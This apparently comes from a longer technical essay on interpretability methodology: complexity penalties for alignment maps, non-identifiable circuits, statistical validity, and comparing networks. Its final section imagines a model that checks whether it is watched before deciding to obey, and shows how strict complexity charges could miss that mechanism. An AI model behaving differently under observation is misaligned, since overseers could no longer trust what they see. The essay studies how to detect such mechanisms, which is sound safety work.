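### Two maps and one hypothesis

Suppose an investigator tests one hypothesis with two alignment maps, on a network that answers True or False. The linear map takes 2,000 bits to state, and 10% of its swaps contradict the hypothesis. The non-linear map takes 20,000 bits, and 1% of its swaps do. To correct the errors, she has to specify which swaps went wrong. If e is the error rate, this takes

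```
−e × log2(e) − (1 − e) × log2(1 − e)    bits per swap
```

or 0.469 bits for the linear map and 0.0808 for the non-linear one. The total description lengths are:

| Swaps | Linear map | Non-linear map |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2,000 + 4,690 = 6,690 bits | 20,000 + 808 = 20,808 bits |
| 100,000 | 2,000 + 46,900 = 48,900 bits | 20,000 + 8,080 = 28,080 bits |

The linear map has the shorter total with 10,000 swaps, but the non-linear map does with 100,000. The totals are equal at about 46,400 swaps, where the non-linear map saves enough bits in corrections to offset the 18,000 extra bits it needs. With a code that used twice as many bits per parameter, that number of swaps would double to about 92,700.

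Bayesian evidence gives a similar result. Its penalty is half of log2 n bits per parameter for n swaps, so at 10,000 swaps, 2,000 bits corresponds to about 300 parameters and 20,000 bits to about 3,000. Because this penalty rises slowly with n, the break-even point moves to about 55,000 swaps.

The other two charges do not depend on n in this way. A held-out test favours the non-linear map at any sample size, provided the error rates stay the same on new swaps. Neither map dominates on an accuracy-complexity plot, because the linear map is simpler and the non-linear map is more accurate. Hypervolume would rank the linear map first if the investigator set the complexity limit below 200,000 bits, and the non-linear map first if she set it higher.

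With 10,000 swaps, two charges favour the linear map, one favours the non-linear map, and the curve does not decide between them. The first two could favour the non-linear map instead without any change to the network.

### Why the penalty fades

Part-of-speech labels are scarce because someone has to tag every word, but swaps need only computing time because the causal graph supplies the predicted answer. The non-linear map's extra 18,000 bits come to 1.8 bits per swap with 10,000 swaps and 0.018 with a million, while its saving stays at 0.388 bits per swap. With enough swaps, any fixed charge becomes negligible per swap, and so does one that grows with log2 n.

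So with enough swaps, description length and Bayesian evidence rank maps by error rate, as a held-out test does. Their agreement adds little confidence, because a map that does the task itself also has a low error rate on new swaps.

Swaps also reuse the same inputs. The 8,100 two-digit addition problems form over 65 million ordered pairs. A map that memorised one arbitrary bit about every problem would need 8,100 bits, or about 0.0001 bits per swap. Treating each pair as fresh data can therefore make the complexity penalty look negligible even for memorisation. A held-out test has the same weakness if it uses new pairs of problems already used to fit the map, so the investigator has to hold out whole problems.

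In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter and colleagues conclude that without the assumption of linearity, there is no principled way to balance a map's complexity against its accuracy. Counting bits does set a rate for trading one against the other, but that rate changes whenever the investigator runs more swaps. She can avoid this by limiting the error first and then choosing the simplest map within that limit, as Gauderis and colleagues propose for whole explanations. The result then depends on the limit, since the linear map is enough at any sample size if she allows 10% of swaps to fail, but only the non-linear map qualifies if she allows 5%.

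### What the invariance theorem guarantees

The invariance theorem seems to offer some protection against arbitrary codes. It concerns Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given string of data. If A and B are general-purpose programming languages, there is a constant c such that

```
|K_A(x) − K_B(x)| ≤ c    for every string x
```

where K_A(x) is the length of the shortest program for x in language A. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) gives the example of LISP and Python, for which a single constant covers every possible string.

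The proof is short. You can turn any LISP program into a Python program by putting a LISP interpreter, written in Python, in front of it. For a given output, the shortest Python program is therefore never longer than the shortest LISP program plus the interpreter. The same argument works in the other direction. In *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?*, Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff (2004) build a universal language by numbering all the others. To run a program from language number e, you write e zeros, a one, and then the program. This adds e + 1 bits to the program's length.

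The theorem does not limit the size of c. Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff quote Andrei Kolmogorov, who expected in 1965 that reasonable languages would differ by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands. That is precise enough for his example, the text of *War and Peace*, but not for many explanations of networks. Hilton's full explanation of his circuit takes 23 bits, the carry map adds about 30 bits to a rotation by the simplest count, and the best and worst descriptions of the animal and colour classifier differ by 352 bits. *Calculating Kolmogorov Complexity from the Output Frequency Distributions of Small Turing Machines* (2012) warns that c can in practice be arbitrarily large, which greatly affects short strings.

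A comparison of two explanations' lengths is even less reliable than a single length. A change of language could make one explanation c bits longer and the other c bits shorter, changing the gap between them by as much as 2c bits.

The theorem also doesn't cover the codes that investigators use, since a bell-curve prior over weights is not a general-purpose language. Doubling the bits per parameter adds 2,000 bits to the linear map in the example and 20,000 to the non-linear one, so no single constant bounds the difference for maps of every size. Grünwald explains in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* that practical methods use more restricted codes because no program can find the shortest program for every dataset, and because with small samples the result could depend on arbitrary details of a language's syntax.

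The theorem is most useful for long data, where c is small compared with the total. But with enough swaps, the map's complexity is also small compared with the total, so the theorem is most reassuring about the code when that complexity barely affects the result.

### Many explanations with no errors

The charges give even less basis for choosing between explanations when several fit perfectly. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for such cases in networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler logic gates. For example, a network could check that at least one input is true but not both, or it could check separately whether each input is true alone.

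Starting from the network, they found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly by themselves. Each circuit had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations of its neurons as logic gates, for a total of about 45,500 explanations. Starting from the algorithm instead, they tested just two candidates and found 159 ways to match them to the network with an IIA of 1, including some for each candidate.

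This did not require very flexible maps, since they only assigned ranges of neuron activations to 0 or 1. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the second. Fewer than 2% of the trained networks had exactly one perfect minimal match, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation.

The totals make the disagreement look somewhat larger than it is, because two circuits count as different even if they share most of their connections. But some of the disagreement is real, since the two algorithms that matched the XOR network propose different intermediate steps.

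When several explanations are right on every input, a held-out test cannot distinguish between them, and none needs any bits for corrections. Their scores differ only in the number of bits needed to state each explanation, so small details of the encoding can decide which one scores best. Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity could not single out one explanation, and they question whether one extra node is a good reason to dismiss a completely different account.

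Statisticians call a quantity non-identifiable if even unlimited data of the available kind could not determine it. Nobody knows whether large language models have this problem to the same degree, because no one can list all their circuits. Training a small network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, so networks with less spare capacity may have fewer. But Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a larger network that tells handwritten zeros from ones. They argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should explain why.

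Finding a unique explanation would not be enough either. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter and colleagues point out that a search could identify exactly one map, which could still be parasitic.

### Interpretability findings as statistical estimates

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis at the time found regions of the salmon's brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. The analysis tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests, so some appeared significant by chance.

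*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has similar problems and that researchers should treat an explanation as an estimate, with a margin of error and a comparison against plausible alternatives. The paper separates four ways for an explanation to fail. Complexity charges help with only some of them:

| Failure | What goes wrong | Effect of charging for complexity |
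|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | The result changes with the sample, seed or settings | Can help, since simpler maps usually vary less |
| Misspecification | Even the best explanation allowed fits badly | Can make it worse by excluding the right map |
| Non-identifiability | Incompatible explanations fit equally well | Helps only if their complexity differs |
| Mismatched claim | The test measures something other than what the claim is about | Does not help |

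The paper also divides non-identifiability by its source. Sometimes the data fit too many explanations, as when many probes fit the same labels, and the main remedy is to restrict which explanations are allowed. In other cases, the network itself has several pathways that could each produce the behaviour, and the main remedy is to try a wider range of interventions. Preferring simpler explanations does not help to choose between two identical pathways, because they have the same description length under any code that treats them alike.

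To find out how much of a result comes from the method, the paper recommends running the whole analysis on networks with random weights. The significance level is

```
p = (1 + random networks that score at least as high)
    / (1 + all random networks tested)
```

With 20 random networks, the lowest possible value is 1/21, or about 0.048. A more flexible map usually raises the scores of the random networks too, so the test accounts for flexibility without measuring it. The text-only baseline does the same for plain-language explainers.

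In one experiment, linear probes predicted the sentiment of film reviews from BERT's hidden states. The probes did much better than chance at every layer, but a statistical test could not distinguish them at any layer from probes on 100 random versions of BERT. For parts of speech, the test found a difference only in the middle layers. The other layers may still contain part-of-speech information, since much of it is available from the words themselves. A score above chance is therefore weak evidence about what training added.

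Estimation error is a further problem for circuits. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, repeatedly resampled the data for three tasks and reran a common family of circuit-finding methods on GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B. The overlap between two circuits, measured as the number of connections they share divided by the number that appear in either, averaged 0.561. The authors tentatively suggest 0.8 as a minimum for calling a circuit stable.

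Changing the method's settings could have a larger effect. On a task about choosing a later year, one circuit in Llama had 28 connections and disagreed with the full model on 19% of inputs, while another had 10 and disagreed on 20%. The two circuits shared only three connections (an overlap of 0.086). Almost any complexity charge would favour the smaller circuit, but its size is little evidence that the model relies on those 10 connections rather than the 28 in the other circuit.

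Instability of this kind does not prove non-identifiability, because some of it may come from small samples or from the shortcuts these methods use to estimate each connection's effect. Better methods could reduce that part. In the XOR network, by contrast, the ambiguity remained even though the search was exhaustive.

### Comparing networks without naming the algorithm

If many descriptions fit one network, it may be easier to ask whether two networks work the same way. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) counts two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Testing for this equivalence doesn't require stating the algorithm.

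Their test, called congruity, compares two networks using variants of each. The investigator makes the variants by altering components that don't matter to the task, so each variant should keep the original interpretation. She then checks whether a network's hidden states are closer to those of its own variant or to those of the other network. If the two networks work the same way, the two results should be about equally common, which gives a score of 1. If each network is always closer to its own variant, the score is 0.

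Sun and Toneva first tried this on networks whose algorithms they knew. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four algorithms sorted the list, and two looked for duplicates by counting. Each algorithm had 100 networks, all at least 96% accurate. Networks with the same algorithm had high congruity. Average congruity was 0.43 between different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting, so the score also reflected how similar two algorithms were.

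On indirect object identification, congruity averaged 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family, and 0.13 between the two. This fits earlier studies, which found one circuit in GPT-2 models and another in Pythia models. If the result holds up, researchers could study a small Pythia model and apply the explanation to a larger one. However, two Pythia models were unexpectedly similar to GPT-2 models, and the reason is unclear.

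The test groups networks, but it gives no way to choose between the thousands of descriptions that fit a single network. It also doesn't remove the problem of flexible maps. Sun and Toneva compare hidden states with linear maps, so networks that store the same variables in non-linearly related forms could look different. Allowing every possible alignment map would make the trivial interpretation, which computes the answer in one step, fit every network with the right output. For language models, the variants depend on an earlier circuit analysis, which may itself be unstable.

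### What four kinds of safety claim need

Call a charge strict if it rejects most complex maps, and lenient if it lets them through. Which is safer depends on the claim.

The weakest kind of claim is that information is present, for example that a model's hidden states record whether it is being tested. Under a strict charge, the investigator can miss this information if it is stored in a complicated form. Under a lenient charge, the investigator may credit the network with something the probe computed. That second error may not matter for a monitor, because a probe that gives correct warnings on new inputs is useful whether the network or the probe does the computation. It matters more if the claim is about what the model has computed. The sentiment probes show how easily a high score can come from the input and the probe.

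The investigator has to intervene to show that a model uses the information when it chooses an answer. A lenient charge makes parasite features more likely here, but a strict one gives limited protection because such features can be simple. Removing the carry map's plane barely affected Llama's addition. This result was more informative than the map's complexity, though other parts of a model can compensate for a removal. A strict charge can also reject a variable that the model uses but stores non-linearly.

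A claim that the network runs a given algorithm needs more, because every step of the algorithm must correspond to a step in the network. If the charge is lenient enough, almost any algorithm for the task may fit, as happened on untrained networks. A strict charge can reject the true algorithm. For example, a test that swaps whole neurons rejects the correct account of the rotated "and" network. Even a well-chosen charge may leave several algorithms that fit equally well. The investigator can then claim only that the network's algorithm is one of those that fit under a stated family of maps. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting the whole set.

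Rejecting complicated maps is cautious when the hypothesis is reassuring, but it can be reckless when the hypothesis describes a danger, because rejection then supports the claim that the danger is absent. Suppose the hypothesis is that a model checks whether it is being watched before deciding whether to obey. Linear maps do no better than chance, and the 20,000-bit non-linear map from the earlier example is wrong on 1% of swaps. With 10,000 swaps, guessing takes 10,000 bits and the map takes 20,808, so the investigator would reject the hypothesis. With 100,000 swaps, guessing takes 100,000 bits and the map takes 28,080, so she would accept it. If the mechanism is real, stopping at 10,000 swaps would falsely reassure her.

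A lenient charge leads to false alarms instead, since the map might perform the check itself. If a very flexible map finds dangerous mechanisms in every network, including untrained ones, its alarms carry no information. A failed search with such a map is better evidence of absence than a failed search with rotations, but it is still limited. Poor tuning can make even a flexible map fail, as probably happened with one Pythia model that had learned indirect object identification. A search also covers only the hypotheses and inputs that someone thought to try.

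Compact proofs use the worst case for anything the explanation leaves out. A gap in the explanation therefore weakens the guarantee, but no danger within the inputs and behaviour that the proof covers can go unnoticed because of it. For now, compact proofs work only on very small networks.
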